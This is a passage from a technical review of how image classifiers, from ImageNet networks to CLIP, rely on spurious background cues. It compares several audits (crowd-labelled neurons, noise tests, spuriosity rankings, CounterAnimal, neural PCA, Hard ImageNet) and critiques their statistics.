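Singla and colleagues also looked for the effect of spurious features in unaltered photographs, using the robust ResNet-50's own activations. For each class, they compared the photographs that the network labelled correctly with photographs of other things that it wrongly gave the same label. They averaged the activations of the class's core neurons over each group and calculated

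relative difference = (average for wrong − average for right) / the larger of the two

and did the same for the spurious neurons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that real airships average 2.0 on the core neurons and 1.0 on a neuron for sky, while photographs wrongly labelled "airship" average 1.2 and 1.5. The relative difference is −0.40 for the core neurons and +0.33 for the spurious one. The mistaken photographs have less of the airship but more of the sky, which suggests that the sky caused the errors. One of their real examples is a fireboat that the network labelled an airship, apparently because of a cloudy sky.

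Of the 324 classes analysed, 84 showed this pattern. In 17 the pattern was reversed. The mistaken photographs activated the core neurons more than the real ones did, and the spurious neurons helped the network tell the two apart. Spurious features can also help with a single photograph. The network recognised a matchstick that was mostly outside the frame because the flame was visible.

Singla and colleagues write that spurious features hurt 85% of the time in these 101 classes, but 84 out of 101 is 83%. The percentage is also hard to interpret without a baseline. A photograph of a fireboat contains no airship, so it will usually activate the airship class's core neurons less than a photograph of an airship does. If the network still classifies it as an airship, the score must have come from elsewhere, and the spurious neurons are an obvious candidate. The reverse pattern requires photographs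 without the object to activate its core neurons more strongly than photographs with it, which should be rare. The harmful pattern would therefore probably appear in a large majority of classes even if spurious features did only modest harm.

The more useful figure is 84 of 324 classes, or about a quarter. In 223 classes, the core and spurious activations did not differ in opposite directions, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The analysis covers only the robust network.

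### Objections to the noise tests

Wang and colleagues, who include three of the researchers behind the revised scores, later gave up noise as a way to measure reliance on context, for three reasons:

- Noise produces unnatural images. A classifier's response to a drake on grainy water may not show how it would respond to a drake on a lawn.
- The results depend on the settings. At σ = 0.25, noise on the house finch's spurious region cost 21.5 points more than noise on its core region, and at σ = 0.4 both cost exactly 60.
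- Models differ in how much noise they saw in training. Many recent ones, especially transformers, train on deliberately corrupted images, so a smaller drop may only show that the model is used to noise.

The last objection weakens the comparison between transformers and convolutional networks. RCS adjusts for a model's general resistance to noise, but it cannot show where that resistance came from. Among the transformers with ordinary ImageNet training, the nine trained with heavy image alterations (ConViT, DeiT and Swin) had RCS values between 0.17 and 0.23, while the five original ViT models averaged about 0.30. Singla and colleagues wondered whether the alterations damage core regions during training and push models towards context. Wang and colleagues' objection suggests instead that such models are hard to compare by adding noise. The scores fit both explanations. The RIVAL10 study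 also found transformers less sensitive to the foreground, but it used noise too, so its agreement is better evidence for the masks than for the noise test.

The finding about CLIP does not hold in general, because Wang and colleagues found the opposite with unaltered photographs. The finding about adversarial training is better supported. Wang and colleagues' test on unaltered photographs agreed with it, and Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022), found a similar conflict between resisting deliberate attacks and coping with natural changes in the data. This support applies only to strong adversarial training, since RCS did not fall with the smaller limit.

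Comparing results within a single model avoids the problem of models being trained differently. The drake class's dependence on water also holds when the noise is matched in size, which partly answers the objection about settings. The count of 34 classes is less certain, because the results for four of the 15 classes that Singla and Feizi illustrate reversed when the noise was matched in this way.

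Wang and colleagues kept the masks for a more detailed test of single features. They greyed out a region to remove its colour, blurred it to remove its texture, or cut it into patches and rotated them to disrupt its shape. Predictions for "European green lizard" depended heavily on the colour of the body, while those for "bookcase" depended on the shape of the books, a spurious feature. Blurring the keyboard and desk improved predictions for "monitor". These alterations are no more natural than noise, but they show which property of a region a classifier uses.

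These tests can't replace photographs in which the context is really missing, such as pictures of a drake away from water. A training set with about 1,300 drakes probably already contains some.

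## What does sorting images by their spurious cues reveal?

The workers had already marked two of the drake class's neurons as spurious, so a program can sort the class's photographs by how strongly they activate those two, and nobody has to look through every photograph to find the drakes on dry land. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) did this for every class with a spurious label, then compared how well classifiers perform at the two ends of each ranking.

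### The spuriosity score

Spuriosity measures how strongly an image activates the spurious neurons of its class, compared with other images of that class. For an image x it is

spuriosity(x) = average, over the class's spurious neurons j, of (r_j(x) − μ_j) / σ_j

where r_j(x) is the neuron's activation, μ_j is its average over the images of the class, and σ_j is its standard deviation, which measures how far activations typically lie from that average. The subtraction and division put all neurons on one scale, so a neuron whose values happen to run high does not dominate the score.

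Suppose, with invented numbers, that the otter class has two spurious neurons. The one for water has an average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and the one for reeds has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Three photographs would then score as follows, with standardised activations in brackets:

| Photograph | Water | Reeds | Spuriosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otter on a bank thick with reeds | 1.5 (−0.5) | 1.25 (+3.0) | +1.25 |
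| Otter swimming in open water | 3.5 (+1.5) | 0.25 (−1.0) | +0.25 |
| Otter asleep on a log | 0.5 (−1.5) | 0.25 (−1.0) | −1.25 |

Adding up the raw activations would have put the swimming otter first. Spuriosity puts the otter in the reeds first because having that many reeds is unusual for the class. The example also shows a weakness of averaging, since the missing reeds cancel most of the effect of the water and the swimming otter ends up near the middle. At least 129 classes have only one spurious neuron, and this cancellation can't happen there because the images are ranked by that neuron's activations alone.

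In the otter ranking, the top photographs show otters in water and the bottom ones show otters on land.

The ranking only compares images within a class, so a score of +1 for an otter and +1 for a hippopotamus does not mean equal amounts of water. The lowest-ranked image in a class may also still contain the cue. Otters come ashore, so the lowest-ranked otter images lack water. But if every photograph of a seat belt shows a person wearing it, the lowest-ranked images can only show less of the person.

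### How much accuracy do classifiers lose without the cues?

The spurious gap is a model's accuracy on the highest-spuriosity images of a class minus its accuracy on the lowest. Moayeri and colleagues calculated it using the 10 highest and 10 lowest of the 50 images per class in ImageNet's validation set, which the classifiers did not train on. If a model recognises nine of the ten otters in water and six of the ten on land, its gap for otters is 30 percentage points.

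Across 89 models tested on the 357 classes with a spurious feature (7,140 photographs per model), accuracy was 10 to 30 percentage points lower on images without the spurious cues. Even the best models did worse on these images. The photographs were unaltered, so the objection that added noise makes images unnatural does not apply.

The gap varied 3.1 times more across classes than across models, so someone worried about context would learn more by asking which classes a model has to recognise than which model to use. Chance inflates this ratio, though, because a model's average gap is based on all 7,140 photographs, while the gap for one class is based on 20, however many models are tested on them.

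Classes with a large gap in one model also tended to have a large gap in others, with an average correlation between models of 0.69. Moayeri and colleagues call this number r in the main text, the figure and one appendix, but r² in another appendix, so they probably meant r. One model's gaps would then account for about 48% of the variation in another's, rather than the 69% that r² would imply.

From this agreement, Moayeri and colleagues conclude that a model's reliance on spurious cues depends far more on its training data than on how it was trained. That is plausible, but models can also agree because they are tested on the same photographs. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding (2021) compared convolutional networks on ImageNet's validation set and found that they all got the same 46.0% of images right and the same 11.5% wrong. Only the other 42.5% could show a difference between two models.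 If those shares held for the sorted images, every network would get the same result on about 11 or 12 of the 20 photographs in a typical class, and the gaps would correlate even if the networks relied on different cues. The effect is probably smaller for Moayeri and colleagues' 89 models, which are more varied than Meding's.

Later models show similar gaps. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, *SpurLens* takes the 50 photographs in which a suspected cue is most evident and the 50 in which it is least evident, and compares how often a model that handles both images and text recognises the object in each set. The gaps again vary by class. For the great white shark, the largest gap ranged from 7.3 to 20.7 points across five models, and the cue was a boat, the ocean or other fish. For the indigo bunting, a small bird, no model's largest gap exceeded 6.7 points. These figures are somewhat too high,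 because each is the largest gap among as many as 32 candidate cues, and picking the largest favours cues whose gaps were large by chance.

### When the cue makes accuracy worse

The gap was negative in 15.7% of the classes, or about 56, meaning that models did better when the spurious cue was weak. The most striking case is "car wheel", where accuracy was 54.2 points lower on photographs with a strong spurious cue than on those with a weak one.

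The cue here is the metal body of the car. A close-up of a wheel fits hardly any other class. A photograph of a whole car also contains wheels, but a classifier has learned several car classes that fit it better. Moayeri and colleagues call this spurious feature collision, where a feature that is spurious for one class is core for another, so it raises the score of the wrong class. In the 2022 version of the paper, they called such features "confusing" and the usual kind, which help a model find the right label, "clarifying".

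Collision is possible for about two thirds of the spurious features, since they are core for some other class, but only about a sixth of the classes have a negative gap. For example, flowers are core for "daisy", but a flower under a monarch butterfly need not change the prediction to "daisy" if the butterfly is easy to see. In the 2022 version, Moayeri and colleagues also scored how reliable each feature was as evidence for its class. Spurious features were generally less reliable than core ones, but for certain classes they were more reliable.

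Collisions are likely in photographs that show several objects, and the data support this. Moayeri and colleagues found such photographs more often where a cue hurt accuracy (80%) than where it did not (8%).

If a photograph shows a sports car and its only label is "car wheel", a classifier that answers "sports car" is marked wrong even though its answer fits the photograph. A negative gap is therefore useful for flagging label errors. Checking the ten highest-spuriosity photographs in each of the 56 classes, 560 in all, would probably reveal many that need a second label or a different one. Searching the 50,000 validation images at random would be much slower.

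*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) provides more direct support for collision. It describes tests on hand-checked generated images that show an object from one class with a cue linked to another. The cue pulled predictions away from the object shown. In sorted photographs, the cue appears together with an object from its own class, so it is hard to tell whether a model has misread the scene or correctly named that second object. Generated images can avoid this ambiguity by leaving the second object out.

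Some of the 56 negative gaps are probably due to chance. With ten photographs at each end, a single error moves a model's gap by 10 points. If the true accuracies are 80% and 60%, one model's gap for one class has a standard error of 20 points. Averaging over 89 models only partly reduces this error, because they are all tested on the same 20 photographs. Suppose the true gap were 15 points in every class, and chance added an error with a standard deviation of 15 points. About 16% of classes would then show a negative gap, which is close to the share that Moayeri and colleagues found. Real gaps surely differ between classes, so this only illustrates that a small negative gap is weak evidence. Chance cannot account for the car wheel, whose gap would lie more than four standard deviations from the average.

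### Does CLIP depend on context more than other models, or less?

Singla and colleagues found that CLIP transformers had the lowest relative core sensitivity of 42 models in noise tests, which suggests that they depend heavily on context. But when photographs were sorted by their spurious cues, CLIP did better than expected on those without the cues, which suggests the opposite.

"Expected" refers to a trend across models. Those that are more accurate on high-spuriosity images also tend to be more accurate on low-spuriosity ones, so a line fitted to many models' results predicts the second accuracy from the first. Effective robustness is how far a model lies above that line. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models with 80% accuracy on images with the cue usually reach 60% on images without it. A CLIP model that scored 80% and 68% would have an effective robustness of 8 points, but it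 would still have a spurious gap of 12 points, the accuracy it loses when the cue is missing.

Moayeri and colleagues seem to state the reverse in their introduction, that CLIP does worse than the trend. This is probably a slip, because they report CLIP above the trend in both their results section and their appendix.

The noise tests resolve part of the conflict. Noise outside the core region lowered accuracy by similar amounts, 7.3 points for CLIP ViT-B/16 and 7.8 for ResNet-50, but noise on the object lowered it by 17.7 points for CLIP and 34.6 for ResNet-50. CLIP's relative core sensitivity is low (0.14 against 0.46) mainly because CLIP is more robust to noise on the object, and the score does not distinguish this from reliance on the background. Singla and colleagues asked for more detailed experiments before anyone drew firm conclusions from such comparisons.

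Another difference is that Singla and colleagues took their photographs from ImageNet's training set, on which ResNet-50 had trained, while Moayeri and colleagues used validation images. For both reasons, the sorted photographs are the better evidence on this point.

The cues came from a network trained on ImageNet, so the gap measures only dependence on cues learned from ImageNet. CLIP learned from captioned pictures on the web and may have picked up other spurious cues, which the gap would not measure.

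#### A test built around CLIP's own cues

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a dataset called CounterAnimal to check this. They took these steps:

1. They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs per animal from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife, using animal names from ImageNet.
2. They removed poor photographs, including those in which the animal was mostly hidden or did not fill most of the frame.
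3. They labelled the background of each photograph by hand, with terms such as snow, grass, water and sky.
4. They measured one CLIP model's accuracy on each background and kept the animals for which it varied by more than 5%. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

The result was 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. Here are five of the animals, with the accuracy of the CLIP model used to choose the groups:

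| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.6% | Grass | 70.9% |
| Black swan | Water | 93.6% | Earth | 68.9% |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.7% | Sky | 55.5% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8% | Tree | 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9% | Hand | 17.0% |

Hands are a spurious feature of ImageNet's rhinoceros beetle class. If people on the web also often photograph large beetles in their hands, the last row may be another collision, in which the hand is a cue for the wrong beetle class.

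Across all 45 animals, this model's accuracy fell from 67.1% to 37.0%, a drop of 30.2 points. That drop overstates the effect for CLIP in general, because the researchers chose the groups to make this model do badly. Accuracy fell by 22.2 to 24.2 points in three CLIP models with the same architecture but different training data, and by at least 9.4 points in all 21 CLIP models tested.

Models trained on ImageNet were less affected than CLIP by these backgrounds, which are cues that a CLIP model learned. In the other study, CLIP beat the trend on cues that an ImageNet network learned. Both studies therefore found that models did better on cues taken from the other kind of model. This fits Moayeri and colleagues' conclusion that the training data matter most, and it means that neither test can rank the two kinds of model by how much they rely on context in general.

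The kind of data seems to matter more than the amount. For CLIP ViT-B/16, moving from a web collection of 400 million images to one of two billion reduced the drop only from 20.9 to 20.0 points. Two collections that were filtered more carefully reduced it to 16.1 and 14.4. The drop also shrank with network size, from 24.2 points in the smallest transformer trained on the two-billion collection to 10.6 in the largest.

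#### Other evidence on CLIP

CLIP's lead on ImageNet's cues might come from having seen the test images, or close copies of them, during training. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing the training images that resembled the test images more closely than ImageNet's own training images do, then retraining CLIP. On the standard robustness tests for ImageNet models, the retrained models lost little accuracy and still generalised much better than ImageNet models of the same accuracy. Similarity to the test images therefore doesn't fully explain the lead, at least on those tests.

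*From What to How* (2025) reports how well CLIP's scores separate true pictures of a class from pictures that contain a spurious cue but not the object, including 50 cues already known from ImageNet. CLIP did better at this than linear classifiers, and larger CLIP models did better than smaller ones. CLIP did much worse with ambiguous names, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and with writing that appears in the picture. ImageNet classifiers don't use captions, so CLIP may avoid some of their weaknesses but have others of its own.

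### Does a gap show that a model relies on the cue?

The spurious gap compares photographs that have the cue with photographs that lack it, and the two groups may differ in other ways. An otter on land, for example, may be further away, curled up or half hidden by a log. If a model does worse on photographs of otters on land, the reason may be the missing water, or the otters may be harder to see.

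The CounterAnimal table shows how closely background and pose can be tied together. A flamingo with sky behind it is usually flying, and one with water behind it is usually standing. The vulture's easy background is sky and its hard one is a tree, so the groups probably separate birds with spread wings from perched birds. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether the background or the pose mattered.

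Mistaken labels can also make a model seem to rely on context. If the neuron labelled spurious for the water buffalo but core for the bison detects brown hide, the water buffalo photographs with the lowest spuriosity are those that show the least of the animal. Nearly any model would do worse on them, even one that didn't rely on context.

The small number of images matters less for the overall result. If the gap for each class has a standard error of 20 points, a model's average gap over 357 classes has a standard error of about one point, so a loss of 10 to 30 points is far beyond chance. The problem is severe for single classes. One model's 20-point gap for the otter, for example, is no larger than its standard error, so it is very weak evidence about that class.

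#### Checks on where the model was looking

The later checks of this inference used CounterAnimal, where a gap in accuracy is likewise taken to show that a model depends on context. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) examined what CLIP ViT-B/16 responded to when it made mistakes. The method groups similar patches of an image, blocks the model's access to one group at a time and measures how far the match between image and caption falls. The groups that matter most form a heatmap. If the heatmap for the wrong label lies mainly on the background, the error counts as background-driven.

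The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused 6.23% of the mistakes in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of all photographs in each group. These errors therefore account for only about 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points between the groups' error rates. Most of the other mistakes were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar labelled as a cheetah. The researchers also found correct answers that depended on the background, so a model can rely on a cue without making an error that reveals it. For example, the model recognised a water ouzel, a bird of fast streams, from the water.

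This seriously challenges reading the gap as a measure of reliance, but the method probably undercounts the effect of context, because a heatmap can only show what is in the picture. Suppose a model recognises polar bears partly by the snow and is given a picture of one on grass. Without the snow, the score for "polar bear" falls, and another kind of bear may score higher. The heatmap for the wrong answer would fall on the bear, so the error would count as a confusion between similar animals, even though the missing snow caused it.

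A second experiment by Agarwal and colleagues suggests that missing context matters a good deal. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 different settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. The same CLIP model's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on the edited images than on the originals. The effect again depended heavily on the class, with three classes losing more than 50 points and three losing almost nothing. Unlike sorting photographs, this test holds the object fixed. But some of the new scenes are unusual, such as a swan in a kitchen, and editing can damage the object or leave traces, so the loss is probably larger than ordinary changes of scene would cause.

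*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) takes the reverse approach, masking out everything except the object before the model classifies it. This should close the gap between easy and hard animals if the background explains all of it, but for some CLIP models the gap barely changed. The researchers conclude that reliance on background cues cannot be the only cause for those models. The remaining difference must come mostly from the animals themselves or from flaws in the masks.

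*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for editing what image models represent, does not apply this caution. It still treats the accuracy drop on CounterAnimal as a sign that CLIP bases its predictions partly on the background. "Partly" is defensible, since swapping the background does lower accuracy, but the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much CLIP relies on the background.

The same applies to the spurious gaps of the 89 models, which can be too large or too small. Harder poses and mislabelled neurons make a gap too large. Collisions make it too small by cancelling some of the cue's help, and a gap is also too small in classes where even the lowest-ranked photographs contain the cue. Researchers could narrow down the bias by pairing high- and low-spuriosity photographs that activate the core neurons equally, so that the otter is about as visible on land as in the water.

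## Do other audits find the same spurious features?

Most of the Maryland tests start from the same 5,000 labels, so a cue that workers were never shown could not appear in the masks, the noise tests or the rankings. Two other audits suggest what the labels missed. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) at the University of Tübingen searched all 1,000 classes with a different method and different people. Moayeri and colleagues in the Maryland group went back to the classes whose labels looked worst and paid workers to outline the objects in them by hand.

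### Neural PCA: combinations of neurons instead of single ones

Neuhaus and colleagues also used the penultimate layer of a robust ResNet-50, though not the Maryland network. They looked for patterns across all 2,048 neurons at once, using principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most. For each class they took these steps:

1. For every training image of the class, multiply each neuron's activation by its weight for the class. The resulting 2,048 contributions add up to the class score, apart from a constant.
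2. Subtract the class average from each contribution.
3. Find the combination of neurons along which the images differ most, then the combination at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on. Each combination is a neural PCA component.
4. Calculate how much each component adds to each image's score.

If c(x) is the list of contributions for image x, c̄ is the class average and v is the list of coefficients that defines a component, the amount it adds is

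α(x) = (sum of the entries of v) × (v · (c(x) − c̄))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hummingbird class depends on only two neurons, each contributing 1.0 on average, and that one component has the coefficients 0.6 and 0.8. In one photograph the neurons contribute 1.6 and 1.8, which is 0.6 and 0.8 above average. The dot product of these differences with the coefficients is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Multiplying it by the sum of the coefficients, 1.4, gives α = 1.4. The photograph's score is also 1.4 above the class average, so this component accounts for all of the difference.

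The Maryland ranking favours neurons with a high average contribution, so it can miss a cue that is strong in only a minority of images. Neural PCA is good at finding such cues because they vary between images. Neuhaus and colleagues found one hummingbird component that picked out bird feeders, which are visible in 15% of the class's training images, and another that picked out parts of feeders in a further 15%.

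Neural PCA has the opposite weakness. A cue that is equally strong in every photograph creates no variation, so it ends up in the constant part of the score and no component represents it. If every seat belt in ImageNet lay across a person, the person could have a large effect on the score and still be hard for neural PCA to find. The two methods should therefore disagree somewhat even if both work well.

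#### Who labelled the components?

Neuhaus and colleagues made an image for each of the 128 components with the most variance, starting from plain grey and changing it to raise α as far as possible within a fixed limit. The Maryland feature attack instead starts from a photograph that already contains the pattern and exaggerates it. If an image that started as plain grey ends up showing a bird feeder and no bird, the feeder came from the network, because the starting image contained no pattern.

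They kept the ten components per class whose pictures the robust network assigned to the class with the highest confidence. A machine-learning researcher then looked at each picture, the five training images with the highest α, and heatmaps made with GradCAM, a method that highlights the regions that most raise a chosen number. The researcher marked a component spurious only if all of these held:

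- The generated picture mainly showed something that was not the class object.
- The five photographs consistently showed the same thing.
- The heatmaps fell mostly outside the class object.

The researcher found 337 spurious components in about 13 hours. A second person checked all of them and removed 15, which left 322 in 233 classes. The second person saw only the components the first had marked, so the check could remove false alarms but not find missed components. The researcher probably missed some, since 45 seconds per class leaves about 4.5 seconds per component. By comparison, each Maryland worker had about 45 seconds for a single neuron, and five workers saw each one.

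### When a cue alone triggers the class

The Maryland workers judged whether a pattern was part of an object. Neuhaus and colleagues instead looked for harmful spurious features, which they define as features that lead a classifier to assign a class to images showing the feature without the class object. Context that only makes a classifier more confident about a visible hummingbird is not harmful in this sense, and people use context that way too.

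Spurious features can harm a classifier in two ways. In a class extension, the classifier assigns a class to images that show only the cue, so it labels empty feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as a freight car and eucalyptus as a koala. Ordinary test accuracy cannot reveal this, because ImageNet's test set has few or no photographs of feeders without hummingbirds. The second kind of harm occurs when two classes share a cue that is more common in one of them. Jets of water appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the classifier labels many fountains as fireboats.

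The forms can overlap. Some photographs show bees on a feeder, and although "bee" is an ImageNet class, the classifiers chose "hummingbird".

### The Spurious ImageNet test set

To measure harm on real photographs, Neuhaus and colleagues chose 100 of their features, one per class, and collected 75 images for each. They ranked the nine million photographs in OpenImages, a public collection, by α and kept those that at least two of four classifiers assigned to the class. Two people then had to agree that an image showed the cue but not the object.

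They scored a classifier by how well it separates these 75 images from ImageNet's own test images of the class. The score, known as AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen real hummingbird gets a higher probability for "hummingbird" than a randomly chosen feeder. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that cannot tell them apart scores 0.5. Here are some averages over the 100 classes:

| Model | Training data | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average AUC |
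|---|---|---|---|
| Tübingen robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| Maryland robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.9% | 0.651 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| ViT-L/14 CLIP | Captioned web images, then ImageNet | 88.2% | 0.912 |

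The robust networks did much worse than the others, partly because they also often give low probabilities to real photographs of the class. More accurate models generally scored higher. Transformers had no clear advantage or disadvantage, although in the noise tests they had seemed to depend more on context than convolutional networks do.

Training first on ImageNet-21k, a larger version with about 21,000 classes, helped noticeably. It has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a network can learn that a flag is not a flagpole. Part of the gain disappeared when the network was then trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The ViT-B/16's score fell from 0.931 to 0.917.

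A classifier with a high AUC can still mislabel many images, because AUC compares probabilities without taking into account which label the model predicts. A ConvNeXt-L pre-trained on ImageNet-21k had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", yet it labelled more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting as quills. The results for "puck" were worse, with an AUC of 0.69 and every image in the set labelled "puck".

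The averages do not measure how often cues fool classifiers in everyday use, because a photograph entered the set only if at least two classifiers had already made the mistake. Neuhaus and colleagues ran a small test without that filter. They collected ten photographs each of bird feeders, of buildings and canals without a gondola, and of American flags without a pole. Their robust network misclassified six, eight and seven of them respectively, or 21 out of 30, so the filter did not create the effect, at least for these three cues and this network.

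### Which features did the crowd labels miss?

Neuhaus and colleagues report that the Maryland labels contain no spurious feature for 46 of their 100 classes. These include hummingbird, koala, indigo bunting, mountain bike and freight car. The labels omit twigs as a spurious feature for indigo bunting and forest for mountain bike.

It is unclear which version of the labels the Tübingen group used, but the full set, which covers all 1,000 classes, is much more likely. The group cites Singla and Feizi, who labelled only 232 classes, but the totals it gives (630 features in 357 classes) are those of the full set, by Singla and colleagues. Singla and Feizi also found spurious features in only 93 classes, and more than half of those would have had to be among the group's 100 to produce 54 matches.

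The list also wrongly includes at least two classes, "bullet train" and "hamper". Singla and Feizi show a spurious neuron for "bullet train". Singla and colleagues show one for "hamper", and adding noise to its region lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 100% to 43%. The number of missed classes is therefore at most 44. The Maryland papers illustrate only some of their 357 classes, so there may be more errors.

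If the two audits were unrelated, about 36 of the 100 classes would have a crowd-labelled feature, because 35.7% of all classes do. The actual number is at least 54, well above chance. But Neuhaus and colleagues point out that the two methods may find different spurious features for the same class. For the fireboat class, both found the water jet.

The freight car class suggests where some of the misses arose. The workers probably never saw a graffiti neuron. Graffiti was one of the examples in their instructions, so they would have had a clear rule for labelling such a neuron if it had been among the top five.

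#### The same network, seen both ways

The audits used different robust networks, so the Maryland network might not have relied on the missing cues. Two results count against this. The Maryland network also gave high probabilities to the hummingbird, freight car and koala classes on images that showed only the cue for each class. And when Neuhaus and colleagues applied neural PCA to the Maryland network, the bird feeder appeared among the top five hummingbird components, while the images for the top five neurons were all similar and had no feeder.

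They extended this comparison to all 1,000 classes, but measured variety instead of counting spurious features. For each class they took the five photographs that most activated each of the top five neurons and counted how many times two neurons shared a photograph, out of a possible 50. The neurons overlapped most for the badger, king snake and groom classes, with 24 to 28 matches each, and three of the badger neurons had exactly the same five photographs. The highest count for neural PCA was ten, for the lumbermill class.

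The workers sometimes judged the same pattern several times, so they had fewer chances to see others. Neural PCA found hands for the king snake class, and the bride, ceiling lights and trees for the groom class. The majority vote could also be unstable. Four of the five groom neurons responded to much the same thing, but workers labelled three of them spurious and one core, and three of those four votes were three to two.

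These are the most extreme classes, chosen because the neurons did badly on them. Neuhaus and colleagues write that neural PCA finds more spurious features than single neurons do in the same network, but give no count for that network. The comparison shows that the top five neurons are often redundant, but we don't know how many cues this redundancy hid.

#### Evidence from 2025

*SpurLens* took its 100 ImageNet classes from Spurious ImageNet, including some for which the crowd labels were empty. Two of these are the tench and the American alligator. Across five models that handle both images and text, the largest gap between photographs with and without a suspected cue was 22.0 points for the tench (reeds) and 24.7 points for the alligator (lily pads). Both exceed the 20.7 points for the great white shark, which does have a crowd-labelled feature. The indigo bunting, which also has no crowd-labelled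 feature, had only small gaps, and the two largest were for a branch. An empty entry in the crowd labels is therefore poor evidence that a class is free of spurious features, although *SpurLens* tests a different kind of model and its largest gaps are somewhat inflated.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes an audit of a newer ResNet-50 on 26 ImageNet classes. For "ox", the researchers listed possible cues, including grassland, carts and palm trees, and generated pictures that showed the cues but no ox. They then measured, again by AUC, how well the class score separated these pictures from real oxen. Pictures that combined cues, showing an Indian person pulling a cart across savanna, brought the AUC below 0.9 for both models they compared. Palm trees affected only the ResNet. Audits that test one cue at a time may therefore understate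 harm, because several weak cues can together have an effect that none has alone.

### Hard ImageNet: outlining the objects in the worst classes

Moayeri and colleagues built Hard ImageNet from the 15 classes for which the workers had labelled all five neurons spurious: dog sled, howler monkey, seat belt, ski, sunglasses, swimming cap, balance beam, horizontal bar, patio, hockey puck, miniskirt, space bar, volleyball, baseball player and snorkel. Hard ImageNet can show whether the workers were right about these classes, but it cannot reveal classes they missed, because their labels determined which classes were included.

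The selection was sensitive to individual votes. One of the sunglasses neurons had a three-to-two vote, so a single changed answer would have excluded that class.

Mechanical Turk workers drew the outlines. To qualify, they had to outline one object from each class and average an overlap of at least 0.65 with the correct outlines (the area both outlines cover divided by the area either covers). Moayeri and colleagues then mixed images with known outlines into the work and removed workers who did badly on them. The average overlap on these checks was 0.76. Five workers outlined each of the 750 validation images, and a majority vote decided each pixel. Each of the 19,097 training images got one outline. The neuron study had no checks against known answers.

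#### Removing the object

With outlines, researchers can delete the object and see whether the classifier still names it. Moayeri and colleagues greyed out the object, greyed out a box around it to hide its silhouette too, or covered the box with a neighbouring piece of the image. In all three tests, an ordinary transformer (DeiT-Small) still chose the original label from all 1,000 classes more than half the time. For RIVAL10's more typical objects, the rate was several times lower.

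They also retrained the last layer of two networks to choose among only the 15 classes:

| Image | DeiT-Small | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.8% | 94.3% |
| Object greyed out | 84.2% | 75.9% |
| Box around object greyed out | 80.5% | 69.4% |
| Box covered with neighbouring piece | 81.2% | 67.4% |

Random guessing among the 15 labels would give 6.7%. These percentages look worse than they are, since "hockey puck" still fits an ice rink without a puck better than any of the other 14 labels. The 1,000-class result is more informative because the network has many more labels to choose from, though some scenes may have no better label there either.

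Adding noise gave a similar result. Moayeri and colleagues used the formula for relative core sensitivity with the hand-drawn outlines. The scores were often negative, meaning that noise on the background reduced accuracy more than noise on the object. Both retrained networks scored about −0.2 at the lower noise level. In the earlier noise study, all 42 models lost more accuracy from noise on the core region, but that study left out these 15 classes. The negative scores partly depend on how the noise is matched to the size of the region. With one matching method, at low noise, the retrained networks scored about the same on Hard ImageNet as on RIVAL10.

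#### Small objects near the edge

The central crop applied to photographs before testing completely removed some of the small, off-centre objects in Hard ImageNet, but it never removed more than a quarter of a RIVAL10 object. A network that answers "hockey puck" for a picture with no puck left in it matches the label, but can only be using the context. Neuhaus and colleagues noticed the same problem with pucks and balance beams, and concluded that networks had never learned what a puck looks like. Two separate groups using different methods agree on both the cue and its cause.

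*Corner Cases* (2025) reports the same relationship in ImageNet more generally, where background cues tend to be stronger when the object is smaller or further from the centre. Howler monkeys are one exception, because they are fairly large and central in their photographs but dense foliage nearly always surrounds them. Moayeri and colleagues also noticed that the monkey photographs with the strongest cues were all taken from below, so viewpoint may be a further cue, which a heatmap would show only indirectly.

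### What the disagreements do to the counts

357 is probably too low a count of the classes with at least one spurious cue. Adding the 44 missed classes gives 401. If the other 133 Tübingen classes match the crowd labels at the same rate, the total is about 460.

Neither figure includes classes that both audits missed. The overlap between the audits gives a rough estimate of the total, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and checking what share of a second catch is marked. The crowd labels covered about 56% of the Tübingen classes. If they also found 56% of all affected classes, the true total is about 640. This estimate assumes that every label is right and that the two audits are independent. Wrong crowd labels make it too high, and features that both audits tend to miss, such as lighting and viewpoint, make it too low. The Tübingen group also chose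 its 100 classes for a test set, not at random. The figure of 640 is too uncertain to quote as a result, but it suggests that two incomplete searches can miss many affected classes.

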